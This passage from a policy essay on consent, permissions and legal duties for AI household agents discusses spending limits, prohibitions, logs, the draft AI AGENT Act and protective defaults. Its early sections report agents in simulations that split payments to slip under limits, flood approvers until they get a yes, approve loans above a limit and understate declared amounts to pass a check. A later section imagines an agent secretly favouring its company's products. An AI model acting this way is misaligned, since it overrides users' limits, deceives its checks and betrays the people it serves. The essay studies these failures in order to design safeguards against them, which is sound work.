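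Permissions can also overlap, so removing one may not end the access. *AC4A* warns of this and leaves the user to manage it. If the parent cancels the plumber's visit but has also told the agent to "let tradespeople in this week", the agent may still let the plumber in. A better system would show the parent the second permission before confirming the cancellation.

### The price and the plan

A spending limit has to cover the total as well as each payment. Otherwise an agent with a $250 limit per payment could pay $240 three times. In simulations for *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), splitting a payment into small pieces always got past the rules when there was no limit on the total, and never did when there was one.

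The limit also works best when it is enforced outside the language model. *Janus* (2026) describes tests in which an agent approved loans. The model kept to a limit stated in its instructions, but when the instructions omitted the limit, it approved six loans above it. A fixed check, separate from the model, refused all six. However, the check relied on the amount declared to it, and in a further test it allowed several loans to be paid because the declared amount was lower than the amount requested. For the plumber's invoice, the check should therefore use the amount leaving the account, not the agent's description.

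A limit is inconvenient when the job turns out to be bigger than expected. If the plumber finds a second leak and the bill comes to $400, the agent must ask for approval, but it should not be able to keep asking until it gets a yes. In the same simulations for *Approve What, Exactly?*, flooding the approver with requests always succeeded when requests were uncapped, and about half the time when they were capped.

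An agent should need to ask fewer questions if the user reviews its whole plan in advance. Programmers also reject an agent's plans far more readily than its individual commands. On Monday, the parent might see four steps: confirm the appointment, unlock the front door when the plumber rings, lock it when he leaves, and pay the invoice. The parent could change any of them before the agent starts.

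Monday's review can't show whether the repair will work, so the plan also needs a pause before the payment. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred agents that paused for confirmation partway through a task to agents that asked only at the end. That preference doesn't show that they caught more mistakes. The pause also requires someone to check the tap and answer the agent on Tuesday, which is part of the work the parent wanted to avoid.

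### Actions the agent always refuses

Some permissions should not depend on whether the user is paying attention when the agent asks. ConLeash lets users state absolute prohibitions in ordinary words, such as never sending outsiders a file that isn't in the project folder. It translates these into fixed rules that override any permission the user gives later. It also tracks sensitive information through several steps, so compressing a private file doesn't disguise it. A household could use the same method to keep its alarm code out of any message to the plumber.

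Such a rule works only if the software recognises the actions it covers. Yan had a language model sort 120 tools by what they could do, such as spend money or delete things, then simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have blocked, and stopped 4% that they shouldn't have. The test set deliberately included difficult tools, so everyday performance might be better, but a household would want a lower miss rate than 14% for a rule that controls its front door.

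People are also reluctant to write absolute rules. Participants in Yan's study who set their own rules chose "never" for only 16 of 140. Every attempt by the agent to read private data went beyond the assigned task, so "never" would have blocked them all without interfering with the task, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. They couldn't have known that in advance, and most left the decision for later. Participants who set rules blocked 20 percentage points less of what they hadn't requested than people who approved each action individually.

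A sensible product might therefore have a few default prohibitions that the household can remove. These prohibitions will sometimes be inconvenient. For example, if a plumber arrives when everyone is out and the alarm is on, an agent that won't share the code can't help, and a parent has to disarm the system from work.

### A second adult's agreement

A parent who has an AI agent book a plumber may be at the office during the visit while a partner works at home. The partner bears most of the risk of letting a stranger in, so it is reasonable for the agent to ask for the partner's permission too. Designers have hardly considered this. According to Michael and Roesner, only one of the 21 designs deals with a malicious user in a system that several people share.

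Park, Lenhart and colleagues (2023), in *Nobody's Happy*, held focus groups with 32 privacy-conscious enthusiasts who had put a lot of time and money into their smart homes. Even these enthusiasts described trouble managing devices that other residents and visitors also used.

Requiring two approvals for every action would be too burdensome, and it would let one adult stop the other from turning on the heating. The rule makes more sense for a short list of actions, such as admitting strangers or spending more than an agreed amount from a joint account. In the plumber's case, the agent could ask the partner on Monday evening, when a slow reply would do no harm. A burst pipe would leave no time to wait for a reply, so the household would need to decide beforehand whether one adult's approval is enough in an emergency.

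### The log and the undo button

A log lets the household check afterwards whether the agent kept to its permission. It might read: "2:06, opened the front door for the plumber, as you approved on Monday. 3:20, locked it. 3:31, paid $180." *Janus* describes a prototype that writes each entry before the agent acts and signs it digitally, so that somebody can later check whether it has been altered. The signature proves what the agent recorded, but not that the record was accurate. If the agent mistook a neighbour for the plumber, the log would contain the same mistake.

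The enthusiasts in Park and colleagues' study wanted to see where their data went, but they also stressed that most people lack the skill or desire to use advanced controls. A daily summary of a few sentences would probably suit most homes better than a technical log. Keeping a log also reduces privacy, because it shows when people come and go. The household could limit this by deleting routine entries after a month.

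An undo function would reduce the harm from permissions that people gave too quickly. For reversible actions, Yan proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel, and an option to undo the action afterwards. For example, the agent could hold a payment to a plumber for an hour, though the plumber might reasonably want to be paid before leaving.

Some evidence suggests that people want this kind of help. In *From Fragmentation to Integration*, Xu and Li (2026) asked 116 Americans to rank nine ideas for AI agents that manage privacy. The three most popular all dealt with information that people had already shared. In *The UX of Things*, a thesis based partly on a study of six British households with smart devices, Chalhoub (2022) likewise concludes in the discussion of consent that people's needs change and that systems should be more forgiving when people change their minds. Neither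 work tested an undo feature for an agent that can open doors.

An agent can't undo everything it does. It can lock the door again after letting a plumber in, but it can't reverse his visit or make him forget the alarm code. The household gains most if the agent asks permission only for irreversible steps like these and lets people correct the others later.

Setting all eight parts for a single visit would take longer than answering the door to the plumber. In Yan's study, writing rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but after counting the time spent on the rules, the time saved was too small to distinguish from chance. A template for tradespeople would make the effort more worthwhile. It could keep the prohibitions, the log and the payment delay, and leave the name, date and spending limit blank. If it filled those in from the last visit, the household would soon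 approve them by habit.

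## Legal duties and protective defaults in place of user consent

A household that approves requests by habit would still be fairly safe if the company behind its agent had to act in the household's interest regardless of what anyone clicked, and if cautious settings applied by default. Several proposals based on this idea would impose legal duties that users can't waive, protect people who never open the settings menu, or ban certain uses of household data outright.

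### The AI AGENT Act

Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, published a draft law on consumer AI agents on June 29, 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) calls it one of the first serious federal efforts to regulate them. The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) centers on the "custodial user agent", which is software that a user has expressly authorized to deal with a large online platform on their behalf, in a way that is documented, limited in scope and revocable. A platform counts as large if it had more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year.

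Much of the draft concerns competition. It would let people send an agent of their choice to a shop or social network on the same terms as if they went themselves. For consent, the important part is the list of duties. The agent must:

- keep the user's data reasonably private and secure
- not handle purchases, accounts or other online business in a way that benefits the agent at the user's expense, causes foreseeable harm, or goes against the user's directions or reasonable expectations
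- use and share data only as the delegated service requires, and never for advertising, behavioural profiling or sale
- act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person
- keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request
- not pass its authority to another company's agent without the user's specific and revocable permission

Users could not waive these duties through a contract, terms of service or "any form of user consent". A company therefore could not excuse a practice by disclosing it and getting the user's agreement, as it can under notice and consent. If the duties applied to Alexa, Amazon could not lower its standard of care by warning in its terms that Alexa may do something the customer didn't ask for.

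The FTC would register the companies that offer agents and could revoke their registration. In setting a fine, it would count each affected user as a separate violation, so the total could be large even when each household loses only a few dollars. Users could complain to the FTC, but the draft gives them no right to sue.

### Whether a home speaker would qualify

Cohen (2026) points out in *Warner's AI AGENT Act Doesn't Mention Your Smart Home* that the draft AI AGENT Act never mentions smart homes. *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, gives shopping, social media, personal finance and travel as examples. But Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, reads the draft as covering Alexa when a customer uses it to shop on Amazon. Under the draft's wording, whether a smart speaker is covered depends on what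 it does.

| What the speaker does | Would the duties apply? |
|---|---|
| Orders coffee from Amazon | Yes, if the user expressly authorized the agent |
| Pays a plumber through a large payment service | Probably, on the same condition |
| Unlocks the front door | Unclear |
| Only dims lamps, through a small company's app | Probably not |

It is unclear whether the rules cover an agent's control of a door lock. The rule against self-dealing is limited to online interactions, purchases, financial accounts, content and account settings, and opening a door hardly fits any of these. The duty of care and the limits on data use have no such restriction, so they might cover the lock if the agent is already subject to them because it also shops.

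Prime members who received Alexa+ through the automatic upgrade did not expressly authorize anything, so the draft, read literally, would not protect them as it would people who chose their agent. The FTC would probably resist a reading that rewards companies for not asking, but Congress could settle the matter by extending the duties to every agent that acts in a customer's name.

Hobbyists have the opposite problem. Someone who runs their own agent counts as its provider, so a Home Assistant user would apparently have to register with the FTC before their home-made agent could order light bulbs through a large shop's new interface.

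The draft would partly protect bystanders. It defines user data as information linked to "a specific person", who need not be the user, so its limits on advertising and sale could cover a courier's faceprint that an agent looks up for a householder. But the agent would owe loyalty only to the user. If a husband asks the agent when his wife left the house, he is the user, and a loyal agent might well tell him.

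Warner introduced the bill on July 21. The U.S. Senate's record of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) lists him as its only sponsor and shows its referral to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Davis Wright Tremaine's analysis of the introduced version describes the same main duties as the June draft. News coverage up to early December shows no hearing or vote. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and Warner would then have to reintroduce it. He may find more interest next time, since Senate Democrats are debating how to set AI guardrails quickly in the next Congress, according to the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026).

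### Loyalty and the company's income

A fiduciary is someone who manages another person's affairs and must put that person's interests first. A lawyer, for example, can't secretly take a commission from the other side. Goodman traces Warner's duties to the legal scholars Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain, who proposed that online platforms owe their customers duties like those of doctors and lawyers.

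Suppose a family asks its Amazon speaker to order coffee. Amazon's own beans cost $12 and earn the company $4, while a rival's equally good beans cost $11 and earn Amazon $1. An agent loyal to the family would order the rival's beans. If a disloyal agent orders Amazon's instead, the family pays $1 more, Amazon earns $3 more, and the family has no reason to suspect anything from the receipt.

Critics doubt that a company can be loyal to its users while it earns money from advertising or sales. Lina Khan and David Pozen made this objection to social networks in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), adding that a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders. The point about shareholders is weaker than it sounds, because they can't require a company to break the law. The objection about revenue is harder to answer, because a company that profits from each disloyal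 choice will be constantly tempted to make one, and legal enforcement has to detect those choices.

Warner's draft treats income from advertising and sales differently. It prohibits using people's data for advertising, which removes that income and the conflict it creates. Davis Wright Tremaine expects this to push companies towards subscriptions or flat fees, and the draft lets them charge users. But it doesn't ban profits from sales, so Amazon would still earn more from its own beans. Financial advisers have similar conflicts, and regulators manage them without banning the business.

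The FTC would have to detect an agent's favouritism towards the company in order to manage it. Goodman warns that such favouritism may be hard to distinguish from an honest mistake about someone's taste. She adds that reliable explanations of why an agent did something aren't available yet. An investigator probably couldn't prove anything from a single coffee order.

Bias would be easier to detect across many orders. An investigator could give the agent 1,000 test orders, each with two products of equal price and quality, one of them the company's own. A neutral agent would choose the company's product about 500 times. If it did so 600 times, chance would be a very poor explanation, and the investigator would not need to know the agent's reasons. This test suits the draft, which makes a company responsible for a "pattern or practice" of violations by its agents. The test would work less well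 for tradespeople, because no two are identical.

Some gaps would remain even with perfect enforcement. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill has no rule for who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority or misreads a vague request, such as by booking a far more expensive hotel than the user expected. A family whose agent hires an emergency plumber for a dripping tap could have the same dispute. Goodman also worries about the FTC's independence, since the Supreme Court in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) upheld the president's power to dismiss members of independent commissions. That independence matters because a registry gives the agency power over which agents people can use.

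### Ring's default encryption

A protective default is a preset that limits what a company or an agent can do until somebody deliberately loosens it. *Ring introduces better default encryption standards to address privacy concerns* (Bonk, 2026) reported on August 26, 2026 that Ring, Amazon's doorbell company, had strengthened its default encryption. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. A thief without the key couldn't watch copied footage. Because the stronger protection is the default, it also covers owners who have never heard of encryption.

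Ring data still goes to the cloud, where Ring uses it to run smart home controls and then deletes it. The household has to trust Ring to delete the data, much as Echo owners have to trust Amazon under "Don't save recordings". In 2021 Ring introduced optional end-to-end encryption, which made footage unreadable even to the company, but owners who chose it lost functions such as person detection. Making this encryption the default would have protected more people at first, but some owners would probably have turned it off to get those functions back.

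The camera's owner can still watch encrypted footage and name the people in it, and encryption doesn't mean a visitor has consented. The MIT students who read reassuring text about encryption seem to have become slightly less careful, so Ring should explain what the new default doesn't protect.

### Data protection by default in Europe

Ring chose its new default and could presumably change it again. Article 25 of the GDPR requires companies in the European Union to process, by default, only the personal data they need for each specific purpose. The rule covers how much data they collect, how far they use it, how long they keep it and who can see it.

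This duty applies whether or not the company relies on consent, so it gives users some protection when the company relies on another legal basis. A company may not need consent to process a request for the weather, but by default it should not keep the recording for longer than it needs to answer the request. In September 2023, Ireland's data protection authority fined TikTok €345 million, partly for breaching this duty by making children's accounts public by default.

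The weakness of Article 25 is that the company defines the purpose of the data processing. It has little reason to keep an 18-month history if the purpose is to answer questions, but a fairly good one if the purpose is to let parents review what their children asked. Regulators can reject a purpose that is too vague, but a company with skilled lawyers will usually find one that sounds specific.

Article 25 also covers only data, so it can limit how long a speaker stores a shopping request but doesn't require voice purchasing to be off by default. Household agents need an equivalent rule for actions that keeps each new power to spend, unlock or hire off until someone turns it on. Under such a rule, Prime members could still have received Alexa+'s conversational assistant automatically, but its ability to hire tradespeople would have been off until they enabled it.

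### Why inertia helps a protective preset

People often leave default settings unchanged, so their acceptance of a default is poor evidence of consent. The same habit makes cautious defaults effective, since people who ignore their settings keep the protection. A company can justify a cautious default without knowing what a family wants, because it needs their permission only if it uses their recordings.

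Even cautious presets leave some households with a setting they don't want. Suppose 60% of households never change a setting, whatever they prefer, and the other 40% set it as they like. The table shows how many households in 1,000 would have the wrong setting.

| Invented example | Preset "on": have the feature, don't want it | Preset "off": want the feature, don't have it |
|---|---|---|
| 300 households want the feature | 420 | 180 |
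| 900 households want the feature | 60 | 540 |

In the first row, "off" produces fewer mistakes. In the second it produces nine times as many, so it is the better preset only if an unwanted feature does more than nine times as much harm as a missing one. More generally, if a share *w* of households wants the feature, the preset should be "off" when:

**harm of having it unwanted ÷ harm of missing it > *w* ÷ (1 − *w*)**

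The assumed 60% doesn't appear in this formula. If only 11% of households never changed their settings, which would match the gap in the organ donation replication, there would be fewer mistakes of both kinds, but in the same proportion. (This assumes that inertia is equally common among people who want the feature and people who don't.)

Song recommendations that nine in ten people enjoy can sensibly be on by default, because they are only a minor annoyance to anyone who doesn't want them. That default is harder to justify for an agent's access to the front door, even if nine in ten households want it, because a wrongly opened door could easily do more than nine times as much harm as having to turn the feature on.

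A company can weaken a protective default by repeatedly asking people to change it, or by making the rest of the product work badly until they do. Europe's proposed waiting period between requests would only make the requests less frequent. Protective defaults are therefore more reliable for settings like encryption, where the company gains little if people change them, than for shopping, where it gains a lot.

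### Solove's murky consent

Lawyers usually treat consent as either present or absent, and its presence can make an otherwise unlawful use of data lawful. Solove argues in *Murky Consent* (2024) that most consent to data use lies somewhere between full consent and none. He considers both the American and European versions of consent largely fictional, but expects the law to keep needing them.

He proposes that weak consent should give a company only a limited licence to use people's data, which regulators could declare invalid. The company would also have four duties: to obtain consent appropriately, to respect people's reasonable expectations, to be loyal to them, and to avoid unreasonable risk.

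Under this approach, a family that kept Alexa+ after the automatic upgrade would have allowed it to answer requests and probably to remember a shopping list. The family would not have allowed it to pass details of past conversations to an outside music service, because few people would expect that. Amazon would have to research what its customers reasonably expect, which is easy for a company of its size, but it would not have to send the family another prompt.

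The proposal fits the evidence on defaults well because it lets companies do very little on the basis of a weak acceptance. But Solove's approach makes the law less predictable. A small company selling a smart lock may not know whether a regulator will accept its use of door records, and it can't afford as many lawyers as Amazon. Solove wants consent to give companies only uncertain legal protection because that makes them careful. Regulators could help smaller firms by publishing lists of uses that are normally acceptable.

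He also wrote about personal data, not agents that act. The duties he describes extend fairly naturally to actions, since a family has expectations about who may open its door. A limited licence is less useful for actions, however, because some, such as unlocking a door, can't be done partially.

### Uses that no acceptance should permit

For some uses, most acceptances are mistakes even when the request for consent is well designed. Suppose that only 10 households in 1,000 would knowingly let a company sell recordings of their arguments. The company asks fairly for an active choice, with no default. As in the earlier invented example, 90% of the households that want the deal accept it, as do 10% of those that don't. Then 9 willing households and 99 unwilling ones accept, so only about 8% of the acceptances come from willing households.

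A ban would take the deal away from 10 households and spare 99 from accepting it by mistake. This reasoning holds only when very few people want something and a mistake does real harm. It would not justify banning an unpopular lamp colour, because choosing one by mistake does little harm. A ban is also easier to justify when the harm falls on other people, as it can here, because a recording of an argument includes someone who may never have seen the request.

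Warner's draft goes further and bans the agents it covers from using people's data for advertising at all, though many people might accept that use. A family that can't easily afford a monthly fee may prefer a free agent that uses its shopping data for advertising. The draft still seems to allow advertisements that don't use personal data, but those usually earn less, so the family might have to pay more or go without an agent.

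### Paternalism and lost convenience

Paternalism means overriding people's choices for their own good. A ban can be criticised as paternalistic when it protects only the person who would have chosen the banned thing. A protective default is much less open to that criticism because anyone can change it, and a duty of loyalty removes no choice that most people would want. Rules that protect a nanny or a courier aren't paternalistic towards the owner, because they protect someone else.

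One provision of Warner's draft is more paternalistic than it first appears. The agent may not manage purchases in a way that "will result in any reasonably foreseeable harm to the user", and the user can't waive this. If an adult asks a smart speaker to order cigarettes, the agent must respect that clear direction but also avoid the foreseeable harm of smoking, and the draft doesn't specify which duty takes priority. Congress could fix this by letting users accept risks to themselves when they make a specific request.

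Disabled and older people may lose more than others from cautious rules. For a man who can't reach his front door, an agent that lets in his carer may make it possible to live alone. If the lock feature is off by default, he has to turn it on once or get someone to help, but if it is banned, he can't use it at all. Repeated confirmations are a serious burden for someone whose speech the device often misunderstands. Someone with memory loss may not be able to find the setting, so the people who most need a feature may be the least able to turn it on.

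The same people can also be at greater risk. An agent that buys whatever it hears could quickly empty the account of someone who forgets what they ordered yesterday. A good setup process could ask about access needs and let the man approve his carer by name for regular visits. That protects him better than leaving permission permanently open or asking him again every morning.

Fixed rules also go out of date quickly. Amazon expanded Alexa+ so often during 2026 that a law written in January to list the dangerous abilities of household agents would have been outdated by August. Warner's list of online activities is already a poor fit for locks. Broad standards, such as the care of a prudent person, last longer, but companies learn what those standards require only after regulators or courts have decided some cases. Lawmakers could make rules last longer by regulating effects, such as spending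 money or letting someone into a home, because those change more slowly than products.

### Matching the approach to the action

| What the household agent does | Approach that fits best |
|---|---|
| Dims lights, sets timers | An ordinary preset "on" |
| Chooses products or tradespeople | A duty of loyalty |
| Stores recordings, footage and histories | A protective default |
| Uses stored data to make suggestions | Murky consent |
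| Sells recordings of private life | A ban |
| Admits strangers, makes large payments | Off by default, then specific consent |

Anyone can correct a light that is too dim, so a formal procedure would waste time. A duty of loyalty suits shopping because the family sees only the product the agent picked, and more approval requests wouldn't reveal the ones it passed over. A short default retention period for stored data protects people who never think about the setting, and a parent who wants a longer history can choose one. Suggestions are usually harmless and often welcome, so weak consent can be enough for them as long as the company stays within what the family expects.

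Consent remains important for unlocking doors and making large payments because only the household knows certain facts, such as whether it is expecting a plumber. But people answer consent requests better when they are rare, and legal duties and protective defaults help by removing most of the requests that don't need an answer. They also protect the household when someone answers wrongly. If a tired parent lets the agent admit the wrong man, a duty of care could still require the company to have checked his name against the booking.
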